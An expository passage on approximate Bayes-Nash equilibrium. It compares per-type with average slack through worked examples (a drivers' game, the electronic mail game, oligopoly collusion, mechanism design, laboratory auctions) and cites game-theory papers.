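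This matters most for rare types. Suppose a firm's survey finds an exceptionally rich oil field one time in a thousand and, under its bidding rule, the firm then bids as if the field were ordinary. If the mistake costs five million euros each time, the average cost per survey is only 5,000 euros. But once the firm has seen such a survey, it expects to lose the full five million by following the rule, and the low average gives it no reason to do so. Its rivals can work this out too, so they should not count on the firm to follow the rule.

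The per-type definition also needs fewer assumptions than a definition that averages over a player's types. It uses each type's beliefs about the other players, but it uses the type's own probability only to determine whether the type can occur. It therefore still makes sense when players have different priors, or when there is no real stage before they learn their types.

Several papers on the difficulty of finding equilibria use this per-type definition. *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium* (Rubinstein, 2016) applies it to two-player games in which a player's payoff depends on both players' actions and the player's own type. *Communication Complexity of Correlated Equilibrium in Two-Player Games* (Ganor and Karthik C. S., 2017) uses it to study how much two players must communicate to find an equilibrium. *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos,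 2026) applies it to games with any number of players, where payoffs can depend on everybody's type.

*Inapproximability of NP-Complete Variants of Nash Equilibrium* (Austrin, Braverman and Chlamtáč, 2011) applies the definition to pure strategies. In its main example, the types are the vertices of a graph in which every vertex has four neighbours. Nature gives both players the same vertex with probability 1/5 and two neighbouring vertices otherwise. Each player therefore believes that the other has the same vertex with probability 1/5, and each of the four neighbours with probability 1/5. Each player names one of three colours and also chooses heads or tails. They earn 1 each if they give the same vertex the same colour, or neighbouring vertices different colours. Otherwise, one of them wins a smaller prize, and their choices of heads or tails determine which one.

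If three colours are not enough for the graph, the prizes ensure that some type can always gain at least 0.02 / 5 = 0.004 by switching between heads and tails. Under the per-type definition, that one type is enough to rule the profile out, however large the graph is, but the average regret over all types could be much smaller. Suppose the graph has a thousand vertices and both players use the same colouring, in which only one pair of neighbours shares a colour. Each player then has at most two types with any regret, and no regret can exceed 1, so the average is at most 0.002.

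Austrin and colleagues also require each type's saving to be strictly less than ε, whereas the other three papers allow it to equal ε. The difference matters for their result, which is for ε = 0.004, because the guaranteed gain may be exactly 0.004. It rarely matters otherwise. With the strict inequality, the natural rule for the drivers needs an ε slightly above 0.2.

### Each type as a separate player

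Game theorists often call Selten's separate players, one for each type, *agents*. If we weight an agent's costs by the posterior, each action has the same expected cost for the agent as for the type it represents. Their regrets are therefore equal, so a profile has per-type slack ε exactly when it is an ordinary ε-approximate Nash equilibrium among the agents.

The drivers' game becomes a game of four agents, 1H, 1R, 2H and 2R, where the number is the driver and the letter is the type. Agent 1H plays two small games at once, one against 2H and one against 2R, and must take the same road in both. Its costs are the original ones multiplied by 0.8 in the game against 2H and by 0.2 in the game against 2R. The agents 1H and 1R do not affect each other, since driver 1 is never both hurried and relaxed. The costs to an agent are:

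| The agent's type and road | Hurried opponent on main road | Hurried opponent on side road | Relaxed opponent on main road | Relaxed opponent on side road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried, main road | 4 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Hurried, side road | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Relaxed, main road | 1 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Relaxed, side road | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

An agent's total cost is one entry from the two hurried columns plus one from the two relaxed columns. Under the natural rule, hurried opponents take the main road and relaxed opponents take the side road. A hurried agent's cost is 4 + 0.2 = 4.2 on the main road and would be 3.2 + 0.8 = 4 on the side road. A relaxed agent's cost is 0.4 + 1.6 = 2 on the side road and would be 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 on the main road. These costs match the original game, and the slack is again 0.2.

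The weights must come from the posterior. With Selten's weights, which come from the prior, the drivers' agents would have a regret of 0.1, and the firm with the rich oil field would have a regret of 5,000 euros instead of five million. If each agent could have a regret of up to ε under the prior weights, a type with probability pᵢ(tᵢ) could have a regret of up to ε / pᵢ(tᵢ) under the posterior.

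The representation also keeps the game small. A player with 20 types and two actions has 2²⁰ (about a million) pure strategies, but only 20 agents with two actions each. With two players, the agents' game always splits into pairwise games like those in the table. A game that splits this way is called a *polymatrix game*, and Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos use the split to extend an algorithm for polymatrix games to Bayesian games with correlated types. With three or more players, an agent's cost may depend on several opponents jointly, so the two researchers assume that each player's payoff is a sum of terms that each involve only one opponent's action.

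### The whole mix or every action in it

When a type randomises, its regret is the average over the actions it uses, so the definition allows a very bad action if its probability is low. Suppose driver 2 always takes the main road and driver 1 takes the side road, except that when relaxed, driver 1 takes the main road 5% of the time. That choice costs 5 instead of 2. The relaxed driver's regret is 0.05 × 3 = 0.15, and every other type has zero regret, so the profile meets the definition with ε = 0.15.

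A stricter version, called a *well-supported* equilibrium, applies the limit to every action that a type plays with positive probability. In the example, the relaxed driver's cost is 3 higher on the main road than on the side road, so ε would have to be at least 3. For pure strategies, such as the natural rule, the two versions are equivalent.

Well-supported slack ε always implies slack ε on the whole mix, because if every action in the mix is within ε of the best, so is their average. Ganor and Karthik C. S. prove this for ordinary two-player games. The converse fails, as the relaxed driver shows, but deleting the bad actions often repairs the profile. If driver 1 stops taking the main road, the profile becomes an exact equilibrium.

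Rubinstein sketches a general version of this repair, based on an argument by Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou. Let costs lie between 0 and 1, and start from a profile with slack ε on the whole mix.

1. Choose a number k above 1. From each player's mix, delete every action that costs over kε more than the cheapest one, and scale up the remaining probabilities. The average excess is at most ε, so the deleted actions had a total probability of at most 1/k.
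2. These changes alter the other players' expected costs. If d other players affect a given player, the cost of each of that player's actions moves by at most 2d / (k − 1).
3. The surviving actions are therefore within kε + 4d / (k − 1) of the best. Setting k = 1 + 1/√ε turns this into √ε · (√ε + 1 + 4d).

If the result were applied directly to the agents of a two-player Bayesian game, d would be the number of the opponent's types, which could be in the thousands. But each agent weights its opponents by a posterior whose probabilities add up to 1, so their combined effect on its costs is no larger than that of a single opponent, and d = 1 is enough. The loss is still considerable, since a slack of 0.0001 on the whole mix guarantees only a well-supported slack of 0.01 × 5.01, or about 0.05.

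One of Rubinstein's proofs has to allow for bad actions of low probability. It turns a polymatrix game among many players into a Bayesian game between two, each playing the roles of half the original players. A player's type determines which role they play, and their action has to name that role because payoffs do not depend directly on the opponent's type. Naming the wrong role earns 0, while naming the right one earns at least 1/2. Because the allowance of ε applies to the whole mixed strategy, a type can still name a wrong role with probability up to 2ε, and the proof has to track this error.

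### Additive and multiplicative slack

The slack so far is *additive*, a fixed amount on top of the lowest cost. With *multiplicative* slack, a type's expected cost may be at most 1 + ε times the lowest it could get. Rubinstein defines a similar version for ordinary games with payoffs, in which every action a player uses must earn at least 1 − ε times the best available payoff.

Under the natural rule, a hurried driver's cost is 4.2 / 4 = 1.05 times the lowest cost, and a relaxed driver's is 2 / 1.8 ≈ 1.11 times. The relaxed driver therefore determines the multiplicative slack, about 11%, although both drivers could save the same 0.2.

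Percentages don't change with the unit of cost, but they depend on where zero is. Suppose we score each trip as 5 minus its cost, so higher is better. A hurried driver then scores 0.8 when 1 was available, which is 20% short, and a relaxed driver scores 3 when 3.2 was available, about 6% short. The hurried driver now has the larger percentage regret. When payoffs can be positive or negative, the expected payoff may be near zero, and a tiny gain is then a huge percentage of it. Rubinstein raises this as a caveat to an earlier result by Daskalakis about payoffs between −1 and 1. Multiplicative slack is therefore informative only if zero is meaningful, as it is for money spent or minutes on the road.

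The word "approximate" sometimes has a different meaning. *Price of Stability in Games of Incomplete Information* (Syrgkanis, 2015) studies players who share the cost of building a network and describes its results as "O(log(n))-approximate Bayes-Nash equilibria", where n is the number of players. These equilibria are exact, since no type can save anything by switching, so the O(log(n)) factor is not multiplicative slack. It compares the players' total expected cost with the lowest total that a planner who knew everyone's type could achieve.

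### The scale of the costs

An additive slack changes with the scale of the costs, and a multiplicative slack changes whenever the zero point moves. For the natural rule, with the same drivers and roads throughout:

| Range of costs | Additive slack | Additive slack as a share of the range | Multiplicative slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 (original) | 0.2 | 5% | 11.1% |
| 10 to 50 minutes | 2 minutes | 5% | 11.1% |
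| 0 to 1 | 0.05 | 5% | 25% |
| 1/2 to 1 | 0.025 | 5% | 4.2% |

The last row uses a transformation from Rubinstein's proof that rescales payoffs from [0, 1] to [1/2, 1], halving every additive slack. Only the slack as a share of the payoff range is the same in every row.

Papers that fix the range at 0 to 1 differ in which payoffs must lie within it. Austrin and colleagues require the payoff from every combination of actions and types to lie between 0 and 1, while Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos require this of each type's expected payoff, whatever strategies the opponents use. The difference matters when we move the correlation out of the prior and into the costs. In the drivers' game, this widened the range of actual costs, so the same slack became a smaller share of that range. Each type's expected costs did not change and still run from 1 to 5, so the slack is still 5% of the range of expected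 costs.

If we double the weight on each minute of a hurried driver's time and leave the other types' costs unchanged, the exact equilibria stay the same, but the hurried driver's regret under the natural rule rises to 0.4, and the slack rises with it. Using a single ε for all types therefore assumes that their costs are in comparable units.

### Types that almost never occur

Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos place no condition on types of probability zero and assign them arbitrary actions after the computation. Rubinstein, like Ganor and Karthik C. S., writes "every type", which presupposes that every type can occur. How a definition treats types that never occur matters little, but a type that occurs very rarely can cause problems.

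Suppose that on one day in 10,000, driver 1 has an injured passenger. On such days, the side road costs driver 1 the maximum of 5, and driver 2 is always relaxed. (We take this 0.0001 of probability from the case in which both are relaxed.) Suppose also that the natural rule still keeps driver 1 on the side road. Driver 2 is there too, so the main road would cost driver 1 only 1. This type's regret is 4, the whole cost range, while no other type's regret exceeds 0.2.

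The per-type slack is therefore 4. It would be 0.2 if the probability were zero, but it jumps to 4 for any positive probability, however small. This jump is the main objection to the definition. If the drivers travel every day, the injured passenger comes along about once in 27 years and adds 0.0004 to driver 1's average regret. Someone who wants to know how well the rule works overall learns almost nothing from a slack of 4.

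But the rule gives driver 1 terrible advice on those days, and driver 1 would ignore it. Sending driver 1 to the main road when there is an injured passenger easily repairs the profile. A relaxed driver 2 then expects driver 1 there with probability 0.2002 instead of 0.2, which makes the main road slightly less attractive and lowers driver 2's regret from 0.2 to 0.1992. The largest regret is 0.2 again. So when a single rare type spoils a good profile, it is often possible to correct that type's action and leave the rest alone.

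Correlation can make the repair harder. The change barely affected driver 2 because a relaxed driver 2 rarely meets the injured passenger. But if driver 2 also had a type that occurred only on days when driver 1 has the injured passenger, that type would always meet them, however rare those days were. It might then want to change roads in response, and driver 1 might want to change back. With the common types' strategies held fixed, these rare types play a smaller game among themselves. That game has an equilibrium by Nash's theorem, but the repair requires finding it.

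## The average definition: no player can save more than ε before learning the type

The average definition puts the limit ε on what each player can save before learning their type. A profile of strategies s is an ε-approximate Bayes-Nash equilibrium in this sense if, for every player i and every alternative strategy s′ᵢ,

Cᵢ(s) ≤ Cᵢ(s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) + ε.

The left side is the player's average expected cost. The alternative s′ᵢ may change what the player does for any number of types at once. In terms of regret, the condition is Rᵢ ≤ ε, where Rᵢ is the probability-weighted average regret across the player's types.

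In *The complexity of approximate (coarse) correlated equilibrium for incomplete information games*, Peng and Rubinstein (2024) call the average version "ex-ante-ε" and the per-type version "every-type-ε". They describe the differences between the two as subtle but important for their purpose.

Suppose driver 2 always takes the main road, and driver 1 lets navigation software choose. The software correctly picks the side road except when driver 1 is relaxed and has a bicycle on the roof, which happens on one day in 100. A bug then makes it pick the main road, and the trip costs 5 instead of 2. Driver 1 could save 3 with this type, which is three quarters of the cost range, but the type adds only 0.01 × 3 = 0.03 to driver 1's average regret. No other type has any regret, so the profile has an average slack of 0.03 and a per-type slack of 3.

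### When the average is what matters

The average definition suits a player who commits to a rule in advance, such as a firm that writes a bidding policy for the year. Such a player has no reason to care whether a given average loss comes from rare, large losses or frequent, small ones. In the driving example, the bug raises the average cost of a trip from 3 to 3.03, so fixing it is worth at most 0.03 per trip to driver 1.

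Many learning procedures also control average regret. Fujii (2023), in *Bayes correlated equilibria and no-regret dynamics*, considers players who repeat a Bayesian game for T rounds and adjust their strategies as they go. Suppose no player could have gained more than G in total, weighting each type by its prior probability, by applying one fixed correction in every round, such as "when hurried and about to take the main road, take the side road instead". Then the players' behaviour over the T rounds, taken together, has an average slack of at most G/T. Under Fujii's procedure, G grows no faster than the square root of T, so four times as many rounds halve the bound on the slack.

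This behaviour is in general an approximate *correlated* equilibrium, not a Bayes-Nash equilibrium. The players react to the same history, so their choices can be correlated in ways that their types don't explain. (Peng and Rubinstein obtain a per-type guarantee, also for correlated equilibria, by running a separate learning procedure for each type.)

Testing by random sampling has a similar limit. Suppose a tester draws 1,000 types of one player from the prior, computes the regret of each, and finds none above 0.2. The tester can be 95% confident that types with larger regrets have a total probability of at most about 0.3%. Together, these types add at most about 0.3% of the cost range to the average regret, but any one of them could have a regret as large as the whole range. A sample of 100 has a 37% chance of missing a type with probability 0.01.

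### Whole strategies or one type at a time

We can write the average definition in two ways. In the first, a player randomises over whole strategies before learning their type, and a deviation replaces each whole strategy with another. In the second, each type randomises over its own actions, and a deviation replaces actions type by type. The first seems to allow far more deviations, because a player can have a huge number of pure strategies and a deviation can choose a different replacement for each.

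Fujii proves that the two versions are equivalent, with the same ε. In a Bayes-Nash equilibrium the players randomise independently, so a player who learns which strategy their own randomisation picked learns nothing about what the others will do. The best deviation is therefore to play the action with the lowest expected cost for each type, whichever strategy was picked. Both versions allow this deviation, and the amount it saves is the player's average regret Rᵢ.

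The equivalence fails when a mediator recommends strategies to the players. In one of Fujii's examples, player 1 has two types and wants to match player 2's action. The mediator recommends the same action to both types if player 2 will play one action, and different actions if player 2 will play the other. Player 1 learns nothing about player 2's action from the recommendation for their actual type alone, but if they see the recommendations for both types, they can work out the action and raise their payoff from 1/2 to 1.

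A third, weaker version requires only that pᵢ(tᵢ) · rᵢ(tᵢ) ≤ ε for each type separately. This is the usual definition of an approximate equilibrium applied to Selten's agents with prior weights. Fujii notes that the average definition is slightly stronger, but the difference can be large when there are many types. If a player has 1,000 equally likely types and could save 0.5 with each, the weaker condition holds with ε = 0.0005, but the player's average regret is 0.5.

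Peng and Rubinstein compare the choice between average and per-type slack to the choice between limiting the regret of a whole mix and limiting the excess cost of every action in it. The two choices are independent of each other, so there are four combinations. Take the earlier case in which driver 2 always uses the main road and driver 1 joins them there 5% of the time when relaxed, at an extra cost of 3. The slack is then:

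| | Average over the actions in the mix | Worst action in the mix |
|---|---|---|
| Average over types | 0.075 | 1.5 |
| Worst type | 0.15 | 3 |

### Converting one slack into the other

Per-type slack ε implies average slack ε, because an average of numbers that are all at most ε is itself at most ε. In the other direction, take a type with probability π and regret r. It contributes πr to its player's average regret, and no type contributes a negative amount, so an average slack of ε gives πr ≤ ε, or

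r ≤ ε/π.

This bound is exact in the software bug example, where 0.03 / 0.01 = 3. Einy, Haimanko and Tumendemberel (2009), in *Continuity of the value and optimal strategies when common priors change*, state both conversions and warn that a reply within ε of the best on average "may be hugely suboptimal" for some types.

Guaranteeing a per-type slack of δ in this way requires an average slack of δ times the probability of the rarest type. With 20 equally likely types, the average slack must be 20 times smaller than the per-type slack. With a million types, it must be at least a million times smaller, which makes the conversion useless for most purposes.

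A more useful bound covers most types instead of all. With costs scaled to a range of 1, let h be the total probability of a player's types whose regret exceeds √ε. Those types contribute at least h√ε to the average regret, which is at most ε, so h ≤ √ε. For example, if ε = 0.0001, then types that could save more than 1% of the cost range have a total probability of at most 1%. With n players, the probability that at least one has a type with regret above √ε is at most n√ε, whether or not the types are correlated.

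The reverse also holds approximately. If a player's types with regret above δ have a total probability of at most δ, the player's average regret is at most δ + δ = 2δ. The average definition is therefore roughly equivalent to requiring that most types have little to gain, apart from the precision lost by taking the square root.

The meaning of "most" depends on the prior, which a modeller can change without changing any player's average regret. If q is the new prior, the modeller multiplies each cost by p(t)/q(t), so a type that becomes more likely has proportionally less to lose. Suppose q makes driver 1's three types (hurried, relaxed, and relaxed with a bicycle) equally likely. The bicycle type's regret then falls from 3 to 0.09, but its contribution to the average is still 0.09 / 3 = 0.03.

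Peng and Rubinstein needed to close the gap between the definitions in one of their proofs. They start from a Bayesian game in which a player may have a worthwhile saving for only one type and play almost optimally for a typical one. They add a third player, the Kibitzer, who picks one of the two original players and a type for that player. Nature then draws the opponent's type from the posterior given that type, and the Kibitzer tries to choose a better action than the player does. The Kibitzer can pick any type with a saving, even one that the prior would almost never draw, so the player has to keep regret small for every type.

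### Repairing the types with large regrets

Correcting the bicycle bug turns the drivers' profile into an exact equilibrium. A similar repair always works when types are independent and there are few players. Suppose the cost range is again 1 and the initial profile has average slack ε.

1. For each player, find the types whose regret exceeds √ε. Their total probability is at most √ε.
2. Switch each of these types to its cheapest action against the others' original strategies.
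3. Because types are independent, every type of a given player assigns the same probability to meeting a switched type. With n − 1 opponents, this probability is at most (n − 1)√ε. The expected cost of each action therefore changes by at most (n − 1)√ε.
4. Regret is the difference between two expected costs, so it rises by at most 2(n − 1)√ε. It was at most √ε for the types left alone and zero for the switched types, so no type now has a regret above (2n − 1)√ε.

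For two players, the repaired profile has a per-type slack of at most 3√ε, so an average slack of 0.01% of the cost range becomes a per-type slack of at most 3% of the range. Raising the cut-off in the first step from √ε to √(2(n − 1)ε) improves the bound to about 2.8√((n − 1)ε), which helps when there are many players.

Only the third step uses independence. With correlated types, a type that is rare under the prior can be likely under the posterior of another player's type. The repair still works if no posterior makes any type of another player more than B times as likely as the prior does, but the slack can be as large as (1 + 2B(n − 1))√ε. In the original drivers' game, the posterior raises the probability of a matching type from 0.5 to 0.8, so B is 1.6. Moderate correlation like this raises the bound only modestly, from 3√ε under independence to 4.2√ε.

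Einy and colleagues use a similar step in a proof about two-player zero-sum games in which one player has finitely many types. They keep that player's strategy fixed and switch the other player's rarest types to best replies. If the switched types have total probability κ, a type of the finite-type player with probability π faces one of them with probability at most κ/π. Finitely many positive probabilities have a minimum, so κ can be chosen to be small relative to it. If both players have infinitely many types, there may be no minimum, and a type may be as rare as the switched types it faces.

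### The electronic mail game

The best-known example of this problem is *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989), by Ariel Rubinstein (Osborne's co-author, not the Rubinstein of Peng and Rubinstein). In this game, two players want to coordinate, but only one knows which game they are playing.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the players Lizzi and Joanna and gives state 1 a probability of 0.51 and state 2 a probability of 0.49. Each player chooses A or B. Both earn 2 if they both choose A in state 1 or both choose B in state 2, and both earn 0 if they both choose the wrong action for the state. If they choose differently, the one who chose B loses 4 and the other earns 0.

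Only Lizzi sees the state. In state 2, her computer automatically sends a message to Joanna's computer, which sends back a confirmation. Lizzi's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message is lost with small probability λ, and the exchange stops when one is lost. Each player sees only how many messages their own computer has sent, and this number is their type.

A natural rule is to choose B if one knows that the state is 2. Lizzi then chooses B whenever her computer has sent a message, and Joanna chooses B whenever hers has received one. Suppose both follow this rule, and consider Lizzi after her computer has sent one message and received no reply. Either the message got lost, which had probability λ, or it arrived and the reply got lost, which had probability (1 − λ)λ. Her posterior probability that the message got lost is

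λ / (λ + (1 − λ)λ) = 1 / (2 − λ),

which is slightly more than one half. If the message got lost, Joanna will choose A and Lizzi's B will lose 4. If it arrived, they will both choose B and earn 2. Choosing B therefore gives Lizzi slightly less than −1 on average. Choosing A would give her 0, so her regret is slightly more than 1.

No other type of either player has any regret. If Joanna has received no message, state 1 is far more likely and A is the right choice. If Joanna has received at least one message, or Lizzi at least one reply, the other player is certain to choose B. Lizzi's average regret is therefore the regret of this one type multiplied by its probability, which works out at 0.98λ(1 + λ):

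| Loss rate λ | Probability that Lizzi has sent exactly one message | Regret of that type | Lizzi's average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.093 | 1.16 | 0.108 |
| 0.01 | 0.0098 | 1.02 | 0.0099 |
| 0.001 | 0.00098 | 1.002 | 0.00098 |

As the network becomes more reliable, the rule's average slack falls to zero, but its per-type slack never falls below 1, which is a sixth of the payoff range.

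The repair that worked for independent types makes things worse here. Suppose Lizzi switches to A when she has sent one message and received no reply. If Joanna has received exactly one message, either her confirmation got lost, in which case Lizzi has sent only one message and will choose A, or Lizzi's second message got lost. Joanna's posterior probability for the first case is again 1/(2 − λ). She faces the same choice as Lizzi did, with a regret slightly above 1, so she should switch to A as well. Then Lizzi should switch to A when she has sent two messages, and so on through every type.

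At λ = 0.01, the prior probability that Lizzi has sent exactly one message is about 1%. Joanna's posterior probability for this after one message is about 50%, so the factor B is over 50, and it grows without limit as λ shrinks. Each type in the chain is rare, but together they cover almost every case in which the state is 2, and the repair changes what the players do nearly half the time.

The chain ends with both players always choosing A. Rubinstein proved that this is the only equilibrium in which Lizzi chooses A in state 1. Each player earns 0.51 × 2 = 1.02 on average. Under the natural rule, with λ = 0.01, Lizzi earns about 1.97 and Joanna about 1.99. Allowing a little per-type slack doesn't help, because the regret at each link exceeds 1. Even with a per-type slack of 1, "always choose A" is the only acceptable profile in which Lizzi chooses A in state 1 and neither player randomises.

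The confirmations cause the problem. If the exchange stopped after a single message, Lizzi would put the probability that it was lost at λ instead of one half. Choosing B would then earn her 2 − 6λ on average. This is more than 0 whenever λ is below 1/3, in which case the natural rule would be an exact equilibrium.

### What keeps the rare types from mattering

The natural rule is an exact equilibrium when no message gets lost. A small loss rate barely changes the probabilities of events under the prior, but it removes every nearby per-type approximate equilibrium with small slack. In *Payoff Continuity in Incomplete Information Games*, Kajii and Morris show that two conditions must hold for equilibrium payoffs to survive a change of prior in every game with bounded payoffs. The two priors must assign similar probabilities to all events, and it must be approximate common knowledge, with high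 prior probability, that the players' posteriors are similar. Einy and colleagues note that the second condition is needed because Kajii and Morris define slack per type. Under the average definition, an earlier result by Engl needs only the first condition.

Common p-belief makes the idea of approximate common knowledge precise. An event is common p-belief if all players give it a probability of at least p, all give a probability of at least p to everybody doing so, and so on. *Payoff Continuity in Games of Incomplete Information Across Models of Knowledge* (2025) credits this idea to Monderer and Samet and calls it the appropriate relaxation of common knowledge for keeping equilibrium payoffs continuous. In the electronic mail game, B is worth choosing in state 2 if the other player will choose it with a probability of at least 2/3. But state 2 is never common 2/3-belief, however many messages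 arrive. After one message, Lizzi gives a probability below one half to Joanna knowing the state, and each later type gives the same low probability to its last message having arrived.

*A Strategic Topology on Information Structures* (2024) similarly connects the two stages. It counts two information structures as close if, with high prior probability, the players' hierarchies of beliefs make approximately the same actions reasonable in every game. Rare types can be exceptions, but for all other types, the beliefs players hold after learning their type must be close.

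Whether a repair succeeds depends on the payoffs as well as the beliefs. Einy and colleagues show that a repair can succeed in zero-sum games even if types form a chain like the one in the electronic mail game, where each player can guess the other's type to within one step. They start from an exact equilibrium and change the prior slightly, which can leave some rare types with large regrets. They then blend the old strategies with an exact equilibrium of the new game. Types early in the chain play mostly the old strategy, types far along it play only the new one, and the proportions change so gradually that neighbouring types behave almost alike. The proof requires the original prior to give every type a positive probability. It also uses the fact that, in zero-sum games, a blend of two nearly optimal strategies is itself nearly optimal. This is not true of coordination games, since two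 people who each blend "always A" with "always B" will often choose differently.

### Types that would certainly deviate

If Lizzi has had no reply and understands her position, she will not choose B. Yet under the average definition, a profile that tells her to choose B still counts as an approximate equilibrium, and the approximation improves as the network becomes more reliable. This is the strongest reason to reject the average definition as a prediction of what people will do. The problem also affects Joanna, whose choice of B after one message is sensible only if she expects Lizzi to follow the rule, when she has good reason to expect that Lizzi won't.

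One reply is that players often do commit. Suppose Lizzi and Joanna program their computers to choose for them before anyone knows the state. Lizzi then can't reconsider when a reply fails to arrive. At λ = 0.01, a better program would have earned her less than 0.01 more on average. If that gain isn't worth the effort of writing it, she leaves her program as it is, and the chain of switches never starts. This reply fails if players can override their commitment, as a driver can by ignoring the software when she sees that it is heading for a crowded road.

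Another reply is that a deviation by a rare type need not matter to anyone else. With independent types, or with a modest factor B, every high-regret type can deviate and the other players will still have little to gain by changing their strategies. The original profile then predicts most behaviour correctly, and the profile with these deviations satisfies the per-type definition with a somewhat larger slack. This reply fails when the correlation is as strong as in the electronic mail game, where commitment is the only remaining argument for average slack.

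## What the slack stands for: indifference, computing error or a wrong prior

In an approximate equilibrium, some players could gain up to ε by changing strategy but don't. Researchers give three reasons for this. The players may find the gain too small to pursue, a computer may have produced the strategies with some error, or someone may have worked from the wrong prior. The reason determines who chooses ε, how to measure it and whether the players would notice the gain.

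### A saving too small to pursue

The economist Roy Radner made the case for indifference in 1980, in *Collusive Behavior in Noncooperative Epsilon-Equilibria of Oligopolies with Long but Finite Lives*. He assumed that firms settle for a strategy that earns almost as much as the best one because finding and using a better one is costly. His firms have no private types, but the argument applies equally to players who do.

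Suppose two firms set prices in each of 100 periods. In each period, both earn 3 if they keep their prices high and 1 if they set them low. If only one sets a low price, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. In an exact equilibrium, both set low prices in every period. Nothing deters them from doing so in the last period, so their choices in the period before can't affect what happens in the last one, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period.

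If each firm keeps its price high until the other undercuts, and sets it low from then on, the best deviation is to undercut only in the last period. This gains 5 − 3 = 2, which averages 0.02 per period over 100 periods, or 0.4% of the payoff range. A slack of 0.02 therefore lets the firms earn 3 per period instead of 1. Radner showed that for any positive ε, firms can collude for almost the entire game if it is long enough.

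The result depends on averaging the gain from deviating over all periods. The total gain from the last-period deviation is 2 whether the game lasts ten periods or a thousand, so if ε stands for the one-off effort of working out a better plan, a longer game does not make collusion easier. In 2005, George Mailath, Andrew Postlewaite and Larry Samuelson proposed measuring each gain at the moment the player could take it. By that measure, the firm can gain 2 in the last period, so with any slack below 1 and no randomising, constant undercutting is the only approximate equilibrium. Choosing between the two measures is like choosing between average and per-type slack, with late periods in place of rare types.

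### Incentives that are almost right

Market designers use the same idea when they settle for *approximate incentive compatibility*, meaning that nobody can gain more than ε by misreporting their type. In *Robust Mediators in Large Games*, Kearns, Pai and colleagues (2015) study a mediator that collects reports and suggests an action to each player, but cannot enforce its suggestions or pay anyone. One of their examples is a routing app, which drivers can ignore or lie to.

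The mediator computes an approximate equilibrium of the game that the drivers' reports describe, and adds enough randomness that one driver's report barely changes the advice to everyone else. A lie can then help a driver only by shifting the other drivers or by changing the liar's own advice. The randomness keeps the first effect small, and the second gains the liar little because the honest advice was already close to the best reply to the others' routes. In games like this one, where costs depend on how many players choose each option, Kearns and colleagues prove that using the app, reporting honestly and following the advice is an approximate equilibrium, with a slack that shrinks to zero as the number of players grows. They also show that in large games generally, no mediator of this kind can guarantee an exact equilibrium.

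The guarantee holds whatever the other players' types turn out to be, so it holds for every prior, correlated or not. It assumes only that each player's payoff depends on their own type and the actions, and that no player has much effect on any other.

A designer who can charge prices can often remove the slack. Suppose a single buyer faces a menu in which each report buys something at a price between 0 and 1, and no false report gains more than ε. The seller cuts every price by a fraction η and lets the buyer choose freely. Switching from an entry originally priced at p to one originally priced at p′ now gains at most ε + η(p′ − p), so the buyer switches only if p′ is at least p − ε/η. The buyer's choice is now exactly optimal, and the seller loses at most about η + ε/η. Setting η = √ε makes this bound 2√ε, which is 0.02 for a slack of 0.0001.

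When there are several bidders, a bidder who moves to another entry changes what the rest can expect. Constantinos Daskalakis and Matthew Weinberg dealt with this in 2012 using a method by Hartline, Kleinberg and Malekian. Their mechanism replaces each bidder's reported type with another so that the replacements still follow the prior. This works when types are independent, because the other bidders then care only about the overall distribution of a bidder's report. When types are correlated, they also care how the report relates to their own type, and the replacement breaks that relationship.

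Correlation allows a different conversion, though. The two bidders from the earlier example value an object at 25 or 10 euros, and their values match with probability 0.8. Suppose each bidder receives 12 cents if the two reports match and pays 48 cents if they don't. An honest bidder expects to receive 0.8 × 12 = 9.6 cents and to pay 0.2 × 48 = 9.6 cents, so the bet costs nothing on average. A liar expects to lose 0.8 × 48 − 0.2 × 12 = 36 cents. The bet therefore deters any lie that would otherwise gain a bidder up to 36 cents. If the probability of a match were only 0.51, the same deterrent would require stakes of about nine euros each way, and with independent types no stakes would be high enough. Like the entry fees that extract a bidder's whole gain, the bet works only between types that hold different beliefs.

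### What overbidding costs in the laboratory

Laboratory first-price auctions provide a test of indifference. Subjects who draw independent private values usually bid more than the equilibrium for risk-neutral bidders prescribes. In *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions* (1989), Glenn Harrison argued that researchers should measure these departures by the expected earnings subjects lose rather than by the gap between actual and predicted bids, because even a large gap often reduces expected earnings very little. On this view, subjects had too little incentive to bid optimally for the results to be strong evidence against the theory.

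A calculation shows how flat the payoffs are. Suppose four bidders draw values between 0 and 10 dollars, all equally likely. In equilibrium, each bids three quarters of their value. If one of them bids 85% instead and the others stay with the equilibrium, the results are:

| Value | Equilibrium bid | Actual bid | Expected profit in equilibrium | Expected loss from overbidding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
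| $2 | $1.50 | $1.70 | 0.4 cents | 0.05 cents |
| $5 | $3.75 | $4.25 | 16 cents | 2 cents |
| $8 | $6.00 | $6.80 | $1.02 | 13 cents |
| $10 | $7.50 | $8.50 | $2.50 | $1.00 |

A bidder with a value of 5 dollars who overbids by 50 cents loses 2 cents on average, which few people would notice. But a bidder with the highest value would have won with a bid of 7.50 dollars and loses a dollar by bidding more. Averaged over all values, an overbidder loses about 10 cents per auction, a fifth of the equilibrium profit of 50 cents. The slack is therefore 10 cents under the average definition and a dollar under the per-type definition.

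The *American Economic Review* published several replies to Harrison's article in 1992, along with his response. Antonio Merlo and Andrew Schotter argued that the strength of his point depends on how subjects choose. A subject who works out the payoff curve in advance can see that it is flat, but one who learns by trying different bids does not face the same curve.

Indifference also doesn't easily explain why most of the errors are overbids. In the example, a bidder with a value of 5 dollars who bids 50 cents too little loses only 1.4 cents. If subjects didn't care about a cent or two, we would expect at least as many low bids as high ones. Flat payoffs can explain why errors persist, but their upward direction needs another explanation, such as risk aversion or a wish to win.

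The experimenters also do not fix ε beforehand. If a researcher infers ε from the subjects' losses, no data can contradict the claim that they play an approximate equilibrium, because every strategy profile is one for some ε. The indifference reading is testable only if ε is set independently of those losses, for example from a measured monetary value of time or attention. The researcher must also know how often a player will use the strategy. Avoiding a 10-cent loss may not justify five minutes' thought before a single auction, but the same five minutes would save 3 dollars over 30 auctions.

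### An error measured on a computed strategy

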